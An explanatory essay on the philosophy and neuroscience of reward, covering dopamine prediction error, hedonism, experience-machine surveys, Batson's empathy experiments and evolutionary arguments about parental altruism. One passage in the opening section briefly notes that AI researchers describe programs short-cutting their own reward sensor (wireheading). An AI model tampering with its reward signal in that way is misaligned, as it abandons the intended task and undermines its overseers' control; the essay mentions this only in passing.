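# How reward-driven human brains come to value external things rather than reward

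## What reward is, and why caring about anything else looks puzzling

Human brains learn partly from reward. Food, warmth, praise and good company set off a signal in the brain that strengthens whatever led up to it, and over the years a person comes to want many things that meant nothing to her at birth. Neuroscientists have traced much of the mechanism. Their findings sharpen a question philosophers have argued over for about three centuries, which is whether a creature that learns this way can ultimately want anything except its own good feelings.

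A woman of fifty has had the same close friend since she was nineteen. She came to love him gradually, through several thousand small rewarding moments (a joke that landed, a lift to the hospital, a question that showed he had been listening), each of which made his company matter a little more to her. If someone offered her a pill that would give her all the same feelings for the rest of her life, but without the friend, she would turn it down, even if she believed the pill would feel better.

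Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, describes a real conversation of this kind in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had argued that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than the actual work. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them, which seemed to surprise Stock. The best-known version of the case is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user likes.

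The refusal looks odd given how the woman came to love her friend. If she learned to do so through reward, one might expect her to have learned to want reward. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, calls this the puzzle of reward and traces it to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. In that field, reward is a single number used to correct the learner's estimates after each step, and an ideal learner is defined as one that tries to collect as much of it as it can over time. In people, these two roles seem to call for different things. A teaching signal should be simple and largely innate, a response to calories, sex or injury, whereas a target should be something that people actually try to achieve, and they try to achieve many things besides calories.

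If one quantity does both jobs in people, then love and science are only means to food, sex and safety, and the best possible life is spent pressing a button that turns the reward signal up. Wireheading means producing that signal directly instead of bringing about what normally causes it. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current through a wire in their own brains. AI researchers use the word for a program that short-cuts its own reward sensor, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that reinforcement learning gives a generally intelligent agent an incentive to do this. Yet people mostly regard everyday approximations of wireheading as a malfunction. De Font-Reaulx's example is compulsive doomscrolling, which people can recognise as bad for them and resist.

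### Three things people call reward

Some of the puzzle comes from the word, which covers an object, a brain signal and a feeling.

When people talk of a reward, they usually mean the object itself, such as a meal, money or a friend. No physical property unites these things, and the body has no receptor for reward as the eye has for light, so Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, defines rewards by their effects on behaviour. They produce learning, make an animal approach and choose, and can give pleasure. His working test is that a reward is anything that makes an individual come back for more, and his examples include whisky, babies and social company. Primary rewards, such as sugar for a hungry animal, trigger the brain's reward signal without prior learning, while others become rewarding through experience. Water delights a thirsty person but matters little to anyone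 else, and Schultz accordingly treats the value of both kinds of reward as generated by the brain rather than contained in the object. This value is the brain's assessment of how useful the thing is for survival and reproduction.

The reward signal is the quantity that drives learning in a brain or a learning program. In mammals, much of it is carried by dopamine neurons, cells that release the chemical dopamine. Many of these neurons sit in the ventral tegmental area, a small patch of the midbrain. According to the review *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, they send fibres to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that is central to seeking rewards; the amygdala and hippocampus, which deal with emotion and memory; and parts of the frontal cortex. Reducing dopamine in animals lowers their motivation to pursue rewards.

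These neurons respond to the gap between the reward an animal expected and what it got, counting any new expectations of reward. This gap is called the reward prediction error. The expectation comes from learned value, the brain's estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, thing or plan. As *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* summarises the findings, a reward better than predicted makes the cells fire more, a worse one makes them fire less, and a fully predicted one draws no response. If a reward comes late, firing dips when it was due and jumps when it arrives. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports the same pattern in rats. Firing rose when an unexpected reward came and fell when an expected one failed to appear, and both changes faded as the animals learned the new arrangement. Of 44 neurons, only 13 individually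 showed a significant change for the unexpected rewards and 7 for the missing ones, so the effect is much clearer across the population than in any single cell.

This is already hard to reconcile with the idea that the woman is seeking the signal. After thirty years, she knows what an evening with her friend is like. If an evening goes just as she expected, her dopamine neurons should respond little while it is happening, but she doesn't love him any less because of that.

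Felt pleasure is a third thing. *What is to be Done?* separates it from dopamine by arguing that if dopamine neurons signalled pleasure, they would respond equally to an expected and an unexpected treat of the same pleasantness, and the facts above show that they don't. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) reviews more direct evidence, using facial reactions to measure what it calls "liking". Newborn babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips or stick out their tongues at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Suppressing dopamine makes rats pursue rewards less but leaves these reactions unchanged. Injecting amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens makes rats work harder for sugar when a cue for it appears, again without changing how much they seem to like it. Injecting an opioid drug into one spot of about a cubic millimetre,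 less than a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, doubles or triples the liking reactions to sugar. Almost everywhere else in the nucleus accumbens, the drug makes rats eat more without making them like the food more.

A rat's tongue movements are only indirect evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything, and Schultz thinks nobody can say what animals feel. He and Berridge's group also disagree about what dopamine does. Berridge and colleagues link it to "wanting", a pull toward rewards and their cues, which they consider separable from learning. Schultz thinks this account conflicts with the evidence that dopamine neurons provide a teaching signal. The dispute will matter later, but we can leave it open here because neither side equates dopamine with pleasure.

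If "reward" means the rewarding object, then the claim that the woman "really wants reward" is true, because the object is her friend. The claim is puzzling if it means that she wants the signal or the pleasure. Even these two can occur separately, since a drug might raise dopamine without giving much pleasure. The pill in the story supplies the pleasure, and philosophers have mostly argued about the version of the claim about pleasure.

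### What a desire is about, and what sustains it

A desire is instrumental if a person has it only because she believes that satisfying it will help satisfy another desire. For example, she might want a bus ticket only because she wants to get across town. A desire is ultimate if it doesn't depend on another desire in this way. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) gives these definitions and adds that a person can have several ultimate desires, which can conflict, and that an instrumental desire can become an ultimate one. The woman may have sought out her friend at nineteen because he had a car, but now want him to flourish whether or not she gets anything from it.

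An ultimate desire need not concern anyone's welfare. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party held in a cathedral. The desire is strange but coherent, even if the madman arranges in his will for the party to take place after his death, when he cannot enjoy it.

What a desire is for and how it arose are separate questions. May uses thirst as an example. Perhaps people want water only because ancestors who wanted it left more descendants. They still want water, and hardly anyone reaching for a glass is thinking about their genes. The philosopher Simon Blackburn calls it the "biologist's fallacy" to infer a person's true psychology from the fact that her genes have been good at replicating.

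People can make much the same mistake about reward as about genes, and May discusses two philosophers who came close to it. Michael Slote argued in 1964 from the behaviourist psychology of the time, which traced every higher motive to a few primary drives such as hunger and sex. On that theory, a learned desire to help others dies out if it stops bringing any primary reward. Slote took this as some reason to think that such desires are instrumental to selfish ones, though he put the conclusion very cautiously and seems to have given it up in later work. Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990, mostly from research on rats, that the brain's reward centre is also its pleasure centre and that people ultimately desire the reward event inside them. Timothy Schroeder replied in 2004 that later evidence, especially Berridge's, fits better with a reward centre that is separate from the pleasure centre but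 can indirectly activate it.

Schroeder's reply is about anatomy, but both arguments also have a simpler problem. Even if the desire to help did die out when the rewards stopped, that would show only that the desire depends on reward, not that the person was helping in order to get it. A plant dies without water too, but that doesn't show that it was growing in order to be watered.

Garson's paper uses this point to distinguish two theories that are both called hedonism. According to inferential hedonism, people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of pain. They want other things, such as a soft bed or a friend's recovery, only because they believe these things will bring them pleasure or are part of what their pleasure consists in. According to reinforcement hedonism, ultimate desires can be about anything, including other people or chimpanzees in cathedrals, but they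 last only because they are associated with pleasure, whatever the person believes about that association. Garson compares the desires in one mind to a population under natural selection, in which desires associated with pleasure persist and the others disappear.

An obvious objection is that people keep some desires for decades without ever getting the pleasure of satisfying them. Garson answers that imagining the satisfaction can be pleasant too. A monk may have a lifelong desire for sex that he never acts on, and the desire persists because he enjoys contemplating it. Someone can hope for world peace all her life for the same reason. A person can also badly want revenge and enjoy thinking about it while knowing that the act itself would probably bring no pleasure. This is hard to explain under inferential hedonism, which requires her to expect pleasure from the act, but it is compatible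 with reinforcement hedonism.

If inferential hedonism is true, the woman wants her friend only as a source of pleasure, so an equally good source should suit her just as well. Her refusal of the pill must then rest on doubt that it works or on an unexamined belief about her own pleasure. If reinforcement hedonism is true, she wants her friend himself. Thirty years of pleasure explain why she wants him, but she judges the pill by what she now wants, which it does not provide. So much of the puzzle goes away, because the argument from "reward taught her" to "reward is what she wants" confuses the cause of a desire with its content.

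### What the distinction leaves open

Even if a reward-driven learner could have ultimate desires for outside things, it doesn't follow that people do. Bishop Joseph Butler tried to prove in 1726 that they do, but May, following Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, explains why his argument fails. Butler argued that eating gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone only because people already have an appetite for food, so the appetite must come before the pleasure and aim at something other than pleasure. But the appetite might itself rest on a deeper desire for pleasure.

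Reinforcement hedonism is not secure either. Its best scientific support is the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson's theory that pleasure and pain tie an animal's goals to its bodily needs by adjusting how much it values each goal. Garson concedes that an inferential hedonist could explain the same findings, so they support his view only if there are other grounds for rejecting inferential hedonism. He also says his view would be undermined if dopamine signals produced both the pleasure and the strengthening of desires, and the pleasure itself had no effect on the desires. He judged the evidence inconclusive, and he has no argument that pleasure is the only thing that could sustain an ultimate desire. Given how separable liking and dopamine are in rats, the role of pleasure looks like the weakest part of the theory. But the theory would keep its structure if the reward signal took over that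 role. The woman's desire can still be about her friend if the reward signal sustains it and pleasure merely tends to accompany the signal.

It is harder to explain why she came to care about her friend himself. For thirty years, whenever he made her laugh, she also felt a glow of amusement. Given that history of rewards, learned value could have attached to the friend, to the glow, or to the café where they usually met. For it to attach to him, her brain needs a world-model, an internal representation of things, causes and consequences, in which he exists whether or not she is enjoying his company. But her world-model presumably contains her own feelings as well. Which of these candidates gains value when a reward arrives depends on how her brain solves a problem that researchers call credit assignment, and the difference between content and cause doesn't determine the outcome.

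De Font-Reaulx explains how people could value external things rather than reward by proposing that reward signals are evidence. Light on the retina informs the brain about distance, but the resulting sense of depth is about distance rather than light. In his view, a reward signal likewise informs the brain about how valuable something is. A manufactured signal would then resemble an optical illusion, which a person can discount once she knows how it works. This explains well why someone would refuse manufactured reward, but it is less informative about what people come to desire, because he defines value only by its role in guiding motivation and allows that learning will go wrong if the signal misleads systematically. His example is a learner whose real target is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar.

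The woman's desire might also change. She refuses the pill based on what she values now, before taking it. A single dose would give her a very large reward that did not involve her friend, and her brain would keep learning, which could weaken the desire. It might also weaken without the pill if he moved abroad and the good evenings stopped, unless she could sustain it through imagination, as the monk does.

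## Evidence that people want more than good feelings

The woman who turns down the pill is invented, and the puzzle about reward arises only if real people are like her. Philosophers first tried to show by argument that they are. Starting in the 1980s, psychologists observed who helps a stranger when it is easy to walk away, and since about 2010 researchers have also surveyed students and online workers.

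### Butler's argument

Butler's comparison of food with stones left open whether the appetite for food serves a deeper desire for pleasure. May reports a second objection, from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, that pleasure doesn't always depend on an earlier desire for something else. Sugar tastes pleasant whatever a person wanted beforehand, and someone with a headache may simply want the pain to stop.

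A defender could repair the argument by stipulating that the desire behind a pleasure is always an ultimate desire for something else, but that assumes what Butler set out to prove. It also proves too much, because it implies that nobody ever ultimately wants their own benefit.

David Hume wrote in 1751 that people sometimes pursue fame or revenge directly and get enjoyment as a consequence. So feeling good after helping a friend doesn't show that the feeling was the aim. Testing this requires separating the feeling from the help, for instance by offering people the good feeling without the friend being helped.

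### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined neuropsychologists stimulating your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached (quoted in Rowland, 2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*). He asked whether you should plug in for life, which he called "a kind of suicide", and presumed that most people would refuse. One of his reasons, according to the New Statesman (2025), was that people value being kind or generous, not just the experience of being so.

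His 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, removes some reasons to refuse the machine. Friendly and trustworthy aliens provide the machines. Everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs to stay behind to help others. Users also forget that they plugged in, so knowing the source of their pleasures can't spoil them.

Nozick used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. The thought experiment is also quite a direct test of inferential hedonism, which is a claim about motivation. Someone who believes that life in the machine would feel better and still refuses it seems to want something besides pleasure.

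The philosopher Matthew Silverstein replied that pleasure determines how all desires form, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this defence needs unconscious desires for pleasure that nobody has shown to exist. If Silverstein's point is only about how desires form, it amounts to reinforcement hedonism, and the person refusing may really want contact with the world. A narrower hedonistic explanation is more plausible. Deciding to plug in is distressing, and people often avoid immediate distress even when doing so means less pleasure later, as when they put off going to the dentist.

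Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the 1974 scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Their written reasons make this weaker evidence that people want more than good feelings. About a third of those who refused the machine rejected some part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Another 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, as the 1974 version requires, which is a hedonistic reason to refuse.

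Philosophers are no better than laypeople at following the thought experiment's instructions. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had either ignored part of the scenario or imagined extra features, compared with 39% of the laypeople. Some said they couldn't ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as likely distortions, since Nozick told his readers to set other people's needs aside. That is fair if the question is what makes a life good for the person living it, but the same answers look like evidence about what people ultimately want. A philosopher who stays out of the machine because a girlfriend would be sad is giving a reason about her feelings rather than their own, since her sadness could hardly trouble someone who had forgotten making the choice.

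### Reversing the choice

A more serious problem is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Felipe De Brigard tested for it in 2010 by reversing the scenario. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, apologises that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

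De Brigard reversed the choice by asking students whether they would leave the machine for their real life, and gave different versions to groups of 24. When their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When they would be multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half stayed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed choice, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which almost anyone would have good reason to stay. The Monaco result is better evidence of status quo bias, because half of those students turned down both reality and a very pleasant life to keep the one they had.

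People who chose to stay in De Brigard's machine may have wanted to keep more than what was familiar. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that in De Brigard's scenarios, unlike in Nozick's, someone who unplugs may lose everyone they have ever known and have to start again. Smith also thought De Brigard's samples were too small. When he put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students, so the effect isn't limited to students. But Smith's version put more emphasis on having to start life anew.

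Weijers tried to reduce the effect of status quo bias with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Rowland reports that 54.5% of the 82 students who read this story thought the machine was the best choice for Boris himself, although only 16% had chosen it in Nozick's version.

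Weijers (2018) breaks down this difference of roughly 40 percentage points in *Experience Machine Experiments*, the slides for a later talk. Removing irrelevant factors accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and balancing the status quo for the remaining 12. On these figures, status quo bias matters but explains less than a third of the change.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, use these results to challenge the standard argument that reality must matter to people for its own sake because the vast majority of reasonable people prefer it. They reply that there is no such majority once the scenario is free of confounds, and that the inference fails because people's answers change so much when the status quo changes.

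Rowland objects that Boris's choice is also a flawed test, because life in the machine is far more enjoyable than life outside it. Someone who cares about both pleasure and reality could reasonably pick the machine when the difference in pleasure is large enough. De Brigard's results fit this, since many more people chose the machine over prison than over life in Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Seventy-three of them chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

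Respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good. This seems less serious than the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests when it says the mistake severely undermines the study. People who didn't care should have split about evenly between the boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Most explained that reality matters in itself. A bigger limitation is that when pleasure is equal, even a slight preference for reality decides the answer, so Rowland's result shows that the preference is common but not that it is strong. The original Boris story gives some idea of its strength, because about 45% of the students chose reality for him even though it would be much less enjoyable. But both questions ask what is best for someone else, which may differ from what the respondents want for themselves.

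In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the usual refusals to psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion. He also points to the virtual world Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. His explanation weakens Nozick's conclusion more than it supports hedonism. A person who rejects a more pleasant life because it is unfamiliar isn't pursuing pleasure either, unless the unfamiliarity makes her doubt that the pleasure will come. Risk aversion may work that way, and it is probably the hedonist's best explanation for the refusals.

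### What people are holding on to

In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of participants accepted a short version of the machine, while 53% accepted a pill. A pill is more ordinary than the machine, which may explain part of the difference. But the study's pill also left users' perception of the world intact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that it poses a different choice, between pleasure and feelings that suit one's situation. With the woman's pill, she would lose the friend, but with this one she would keep him and feel better as well. Many people seem willing to accept manufactured pleasure on those terms.

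Other people are also a large part of what respondents want from reality. In 2018, Weijers asked 140 American online workers whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences and no health problems. Each machine held only one user, so everyone they met inside would be a simulation. He told them to ignore the effects on their families, and 42% said they should accept. Another 101 people read the same story but were also told that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact again. Of this group, 68% said they should accept.

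This is roughly what we would expect if people care more about particular friends and relatives than about reality in the abstract. But a world without them would also be lonelier, so a hedonist can explain the rise too. Weijers also looked for personal traits that predicted the choice. In the first group, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed that week were more likely to accept. He had not yet corrected for the large number of traits he tested, so these links may be due to chance.

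Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, points out that Nozick's experience machine offers more than pleasure. It offers a rich life of experiences, perhaps including chances to pursue truth or beauty. Inglis proposed a machine that supplies only pleasure and found that people widely rejected it. The share of people who accept an ordinary experience machine therefore probably overstates how many want only to feel good.

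If people care about particular things, they should care whether they have the original or a copy. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested this on young children in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), using a conjuring trick that appeared to copy objects. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an object they were attached to than a copy of a favourite toy. In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its copy, but they did not prefer the original when the object was valuable for a different reason.

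A hedonist can answer that a child who knows she has the copy will enjoy it less. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a case that avoids this problem. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. A second businessman has exactly the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. The two lives contain the same amount of pleasure, yet the first seems better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements distort such comparisons, because a life in contact with reality can also do good for others.

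### Helping when it is easy to leave

According to one story, Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. Asked how this fitted his theory, he said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. May uses the story to show how easily a believer in universal self-interest can explain an apparent counterexample. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson designed experiments whose results would be harder to explain in this way.

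Batson started from the finding that people who feel more empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. Experimenters can raise empathy by describing the person as similar to the participant, or by asking the participant to imagine how that person feels. But people may help only to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer, in which case leaving should work just as well. Batson therefore compared how often people helped when leaving was easy and when it was hard. If participants with high empathy only wanted to reduce their own discomfort, they should have helped less often when leaving was easy, but in repeated experiments they didn't.

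This result rules out only the explanation that people help to relieve discomfort that would end if they left. Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy produces a lingering sadness, and that people help to cheer themselves up. On this theory, someone who expects to feel better soon without helping should have less reason to help. *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) describes how Batson's group tested this prediction in 1989. The experimenters told some participants that they were about to watch a video that would make them very happy, and told others that theirs would make them moderately sad. They had each participant name a film or programme of the relevant kind, and checked that participants' expectations about their mood had changed. Participants with high empathy still tended to help when they expected the happy video.

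According to *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (Brunero, 2002), Sober and Wilson were not persuaded. They argued that one can always explain the result by inventing another internal reward, such as escaping guilt or getting a warm feeling. As for the video, they suggested that not just any pleasant experience will relieve sadness about a particular person's suffering. They also compared people who help for such rewards to a heroin addict who can get the drug only by helping others, and thought that neither was an altruist.

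May replies that the suggestion about sadness can mean two things. On one reading, the helper wants to feel better and believes that only helping will work. But it is unclear why she would believe this when the experimenters have just promised her a video that will make her happy. May compares this case to a study in which people who have heard a joke then choose a comedy on television. The joke has probably made them want a comedy. It would be odd to suppose that they want entertainment in general and have concluded that only a comedy can entertain them.

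The other possibility is that the helper wants her sadness to be relieved by this person getting help. Her desire then can't be satisfied unless the other person benefits, which May argues makes it no longer egoistic. His example is a tennis player who ultimately wants a game that both she and her friend enjoy.

May's second point is convincing. The first is weaker, because Lincoln might reasonably have believed that no entertainment would stop him worrying about the piglets. The obvious reason is that he cared about them, but involuntary distress at the sight of suffering could also explain it. May mentions another weakness in Batson's approach, which Cialdini complained about. Batson tests one self-interested motive at a time, so if different motives operate in different experiments, a mixture of them could still explain the results even after each has been ruled out once.

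Brunero answers the internal-reward objection more generally by arguing that an internal reward threatens altruism only if the helper is aiming at it. The addict helps because he believes it will get him heroin. In Brunero's other example, Barry wants his father to be healthy and gets a warm feeling from having that desire, but he need not believe anything about the feeling. The feeling may help explain why he has the desire, but it doesn't make him want his father's health as a means to the feeling. This is the same distinction as the one between inferential and reinforcement hedonism. Batson's data are compatible with rewards that merely sustain the desire to help.

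Sober and Wilson accepted that people have altruistic ultimate desires, but thought evolutionary theory was the way to show it. The experiments already make purely self-interested explanations seem less plausible, and universal egoism is false if even one person has one ultimate desire for someone else's good. The experiments don't show that everyone has such desires or that these desires usually outweigh self-interested ones. Many people say they would choose reality, and some help a stranger when they could leave, but 42% of the online workers in the 2018 survey thought they should take the machine. An explanation of how people learn from reward to value external things also has to allow for those workers.

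## Whether natural selection favours desires for external states over desires for pleasure

In *Unto Others* (1998), Sober and Wilson asked which motives natural selection was likely to have produced. Their main example is parental care. Human children need help for many years, and parents who don't provide it may never have grandchildren, so selection has almost certainly shaped whatever makes parents help. Hardly anyone doubts that parents want their children to live and be healthy, but people disagree about whether they want this for its own sake or only as a means to their own pleasure.

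Parental care also avoids a dispute among biologists about how often altruism evolves. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's own inclusive fitness (roughly, the number of copies of its genes in later generations) and raises another organism's, so even a plant could be altruistic in this sense. A mother who feeds her baby usually spreads her own genes, so her behaviour usually isn't altruistic in the biological sense. But Stich (2006) points out in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* that it is still altruistic in the psychological sense if she ultimately wants the baby to be well.

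### Two ways to build a parent

Sober and Wilson compare two kinds of parent. An altruistic parent has an ultimate desire for her child's welfare. A hedonistic parent ultimately wants only pleasure and the absence of pain, but she feels good when her child does well and bad when it does badly. A parent could also have both motives, which would still refute hedonism.

Selection can spread a trait only if some ancestors already had it. Both designs are made of beliefs and desires, so Sober and Wilson see no reason to think one was less available than the other. They also expect the two to use about the same amount of energy. Garson illustrates this with the thoughts "you eat ice cream" and "I eat ice cream", which presumably take the same number of calories to represent. The remaining question is how reliably each design gets a parent to help a child in need.

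The altruistic parent notices that her child needs help, works out what would help most, and does it because she wants her child helped. Stich also describes two hedonistic parents. One helps because she believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't. The other already feels bad because her child needs help, recognises the feeling and its cause, and believes that helping will end it. Both have everything the altruistic parent has, including the desire to help, but they need extra steps to produce that desire.

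The extra steps matter because direct control is usually more reliable than indirect control. A thermostat that measures a room's temperature will normally regulate its heating better than one that measures the outdoor temperature, which is useful only to the extent that the two are correlated. Similarly, a hedonistic parent responds to her own feelings, which protect her child only to the extent that they track the child's needs. Sober and Wilson add that having two routes to the same action is better than having one, which is why engineers fit backup systems to the space shuttle. A parent who desires both her own pleasure and her child's welfare could still help if one of these motives failed.

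Suppose, using invented numbers, that every parent notices her child's need with probability 0.95. The altruistic parent's desire to help then leads her to act with probability 0.98, and otherwise loses to another desire. The hedonistic parent must feel enough distress (probability 0.95) and believe that helping will relieve it (probability 0.90). A parent with both motives who notices the need fails to help only if both motives fail. If they fail independently, the probability of this is 0.02 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), or 0.0029.

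| Design | Calculation | Probability of helping | Failures per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct desire | 0.95 × 0.98 | 0.931 | 69 |
| Desire for relief from distress | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.812 | 188 |
| Both | 0.95 × (1 − 0.0029) | 0.947 | 53 |

The parent with both motives fails in 53 emergencies, 50 of which she never notices. The hedonistic parent fails nearly three times as often as the altruistic one, but this depends entirely on the numbers for distress and belief. Most of the debate is about whether selection could have raised those numbers.

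### Whether distress is a weak link

Sober and Wilson doubt that believing a child is in trouble would distress a parent reliably enough. Sometimes a parent would see the trouble and feel very little. The feelings would also need the right strength. A parent would have to get more pleasure from seeing her child do well than from chocolate ice cream or a head massage, which might require what they call "tricky engineering".

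Stich agrees that the link would be imperfect and need careful tuning, but points out that the same is true of fear. Evolution could in principle have given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, without any fear. People evolved fear anyway, and it is well tuned, since a tiger on the path frightens them much more than the prospect of stubbing a toe while running away. Stich also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with observing that the altruistic design needs tuning too, because an altruistic parent has many other ultimate desires and something has to ensure that concern for her child usually takes priority. Moreover, a hedonist can act to prevent future distress without feeling bad at the time.

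Fear is good evidence that selection can make feelings arise reliably, but much weaker evidence that people act to get rid of those feelings. Someone running from a tiger is frightened but may simply want to get away from it. Similarly, a parent's distress might direct her attention to her child and strengthen her desire to help, without relief being her goal. So checking whether parents feel distress can't tell us whether they ultimately want to help their children or to relieve their own distress.

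The argument from backups has a different weakness. Stich notes that evolved organisms often lack backups. People have no spare heart or liver, for example. Engineers also leave backups out, as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia showed. A backup takes resources to build and maintain, and Sober and Wilson don't show that a second motive for parental care would justify them. In the invented example, adding a hedonistic motive to the altruistic parent prevents only 16 more failures per 1,000 emergencies, so a fairly small disadvantage could outweigh the benefit, whereas adding a direct desire for the child's welfare to the hedonistic parent prevents 135. If parents started out as hedonists, selection would therefore have strongly favoured adding an ultimate desire for the child's welfare, provided that the belief about relief was as fragile as the example assumes.

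### A belief that experience cannot change

Sober and Wilson's best argument depends on that belief being fragile. Suppose a hedonistic parent looks after her child and finds it doesn't make her feel better. If she learns from experience, she should become less inclined to do it again, because instrumental desires tend to fade when their expected benefits don't arrive. Her desire to look after the child would survive only if she were, in their words, "trapped by an unalterable illusion".

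Stich corrects one detail by noting that the disappointed parent might decide she chose the wrong way to help, try something else next time, and keep her belief that helping brings relief. But this belief is still a claim about the world, so evidence or a mistaken theory picked up from someone else could undermine it. A parent who lost it would stop caring for her child altogether, except by accident. This is much more serious than an occasional failure to feel distress, and Stich calls the argument powerful and original.

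He nevertheless rejects it, because the mind also contains belief-like states that ordinary evidence can't easily change. He calls these states sub-doxastic, meaning below the level of belief. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, proposes that people speak by following grammatical rules that they can't observe in themselves. A speaker may have completely mistaken opinions about these rules and still speak just as well. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that children are born with basic assumptions about physical objects and numbers. People later learn better theories, but the old assumptions still affect how they perform in experiments.

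Selection might have fixed the parent's assumption that helping brings relief in the same way, even if it is sometimes false. Her desire to help would then be as secure as the altruist's, but Stich still counts it as instrumental because she has it only because she represents helping as a way to feel better. In the invented example, the probability of the belief rises from 0.90 to 1, so the hedonistic parent helps with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, compared with 0.931 for the altruistic parent. If distress is also as reliable as the direct desire, at 0.98, both parents help with probability 0.931, and neither has a reliability advantage for selection to favour. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson's argument can't rule out that parents are hedonists.

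Garson replies that the hedonistic design still has more parts that can fail. For example, a genetic mutation might prevent the fixed assumption from developing. If this happened to one parent in a thousand, the probability in the example would fall from 0.931 to 0.930. Garson argues that even very small differences in fitness can have large effects over long periods of evolution. This is true, but the argument then depends on everything else being almost exactly equal. An advantage of one in a thousand would disappear if other desires overrode the altruist's concern for her child slightly more often than they overrode the hedonist's distress, and nobody has measured how often either happens.

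Stich's proposal also depends on which assumption is fixed. A parent who is certain that helping will end her distress can still discover that earplugs would end it too. To keep her helping reliably, selection would also have to stop her from using easier ways to feel better. A hedonist who wants to avoid future distress is more reliable, because her fixed assumption is that she will feel bad unless she helps. She might even refuse a pill meant to make her happy while her child went hungry. She could sincerely say that the pill would work and still refuse it because of an assumption she could neither notice nor revise.

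If parents are like this, their refusal to abandon their children for an experience machine is poor evidence against hedonism. But the explanation doesn't extend easily to the woman and her friend. People have had children throughout human evolution, so an inborn assumption about children is at least plausible, whereas she met her friend at nineteen. A hedonist would need to explain how experience could give her an assumption about this particular man that later experience couldn't change.

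### Whether hedonism can always be rescued

Sober and Wilson objected to Batson's experiments that a hedonist can always suggest another internal reward. Harman (2000), in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?*, argues that defending this objection weakens their own evolutionary argument. To show that a hedonistic explanation will always be available, Sober and Wilson would need a general procedure for turning any account of motivation into a hedonistic one. But anyone with such a procedure could also apply it to the altruistic parent in their evolutionary argument.

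Stich's fixed assumption looks like part of such a procedure. It turns an altruistic parent into a hedonist who behaves in almost the same way. Brunero similarly argues that if internal rewards are a problem for the psychologists' case for altruism, they are also a problem for the evolutionary case.

Sober and Wilson could reply that a hedonistic explanation can be available without being likely, because each extra belief needed to rescue hedonism is another part that evolution must build and maintain. But this reply also supports Batson's argument. If extra beliefs make hedonism less plausible in parents, they should also make it less plausible in the American students he studied. Both arguments also assume that people tend to drop an instrumental desire once they stop believing it will get them what they ultimately want. If this assumption is sound for ancestral parents, it is probably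 sound for the students too. It is therefore more consistent to count both arguments as moderate evidence against hedonism.

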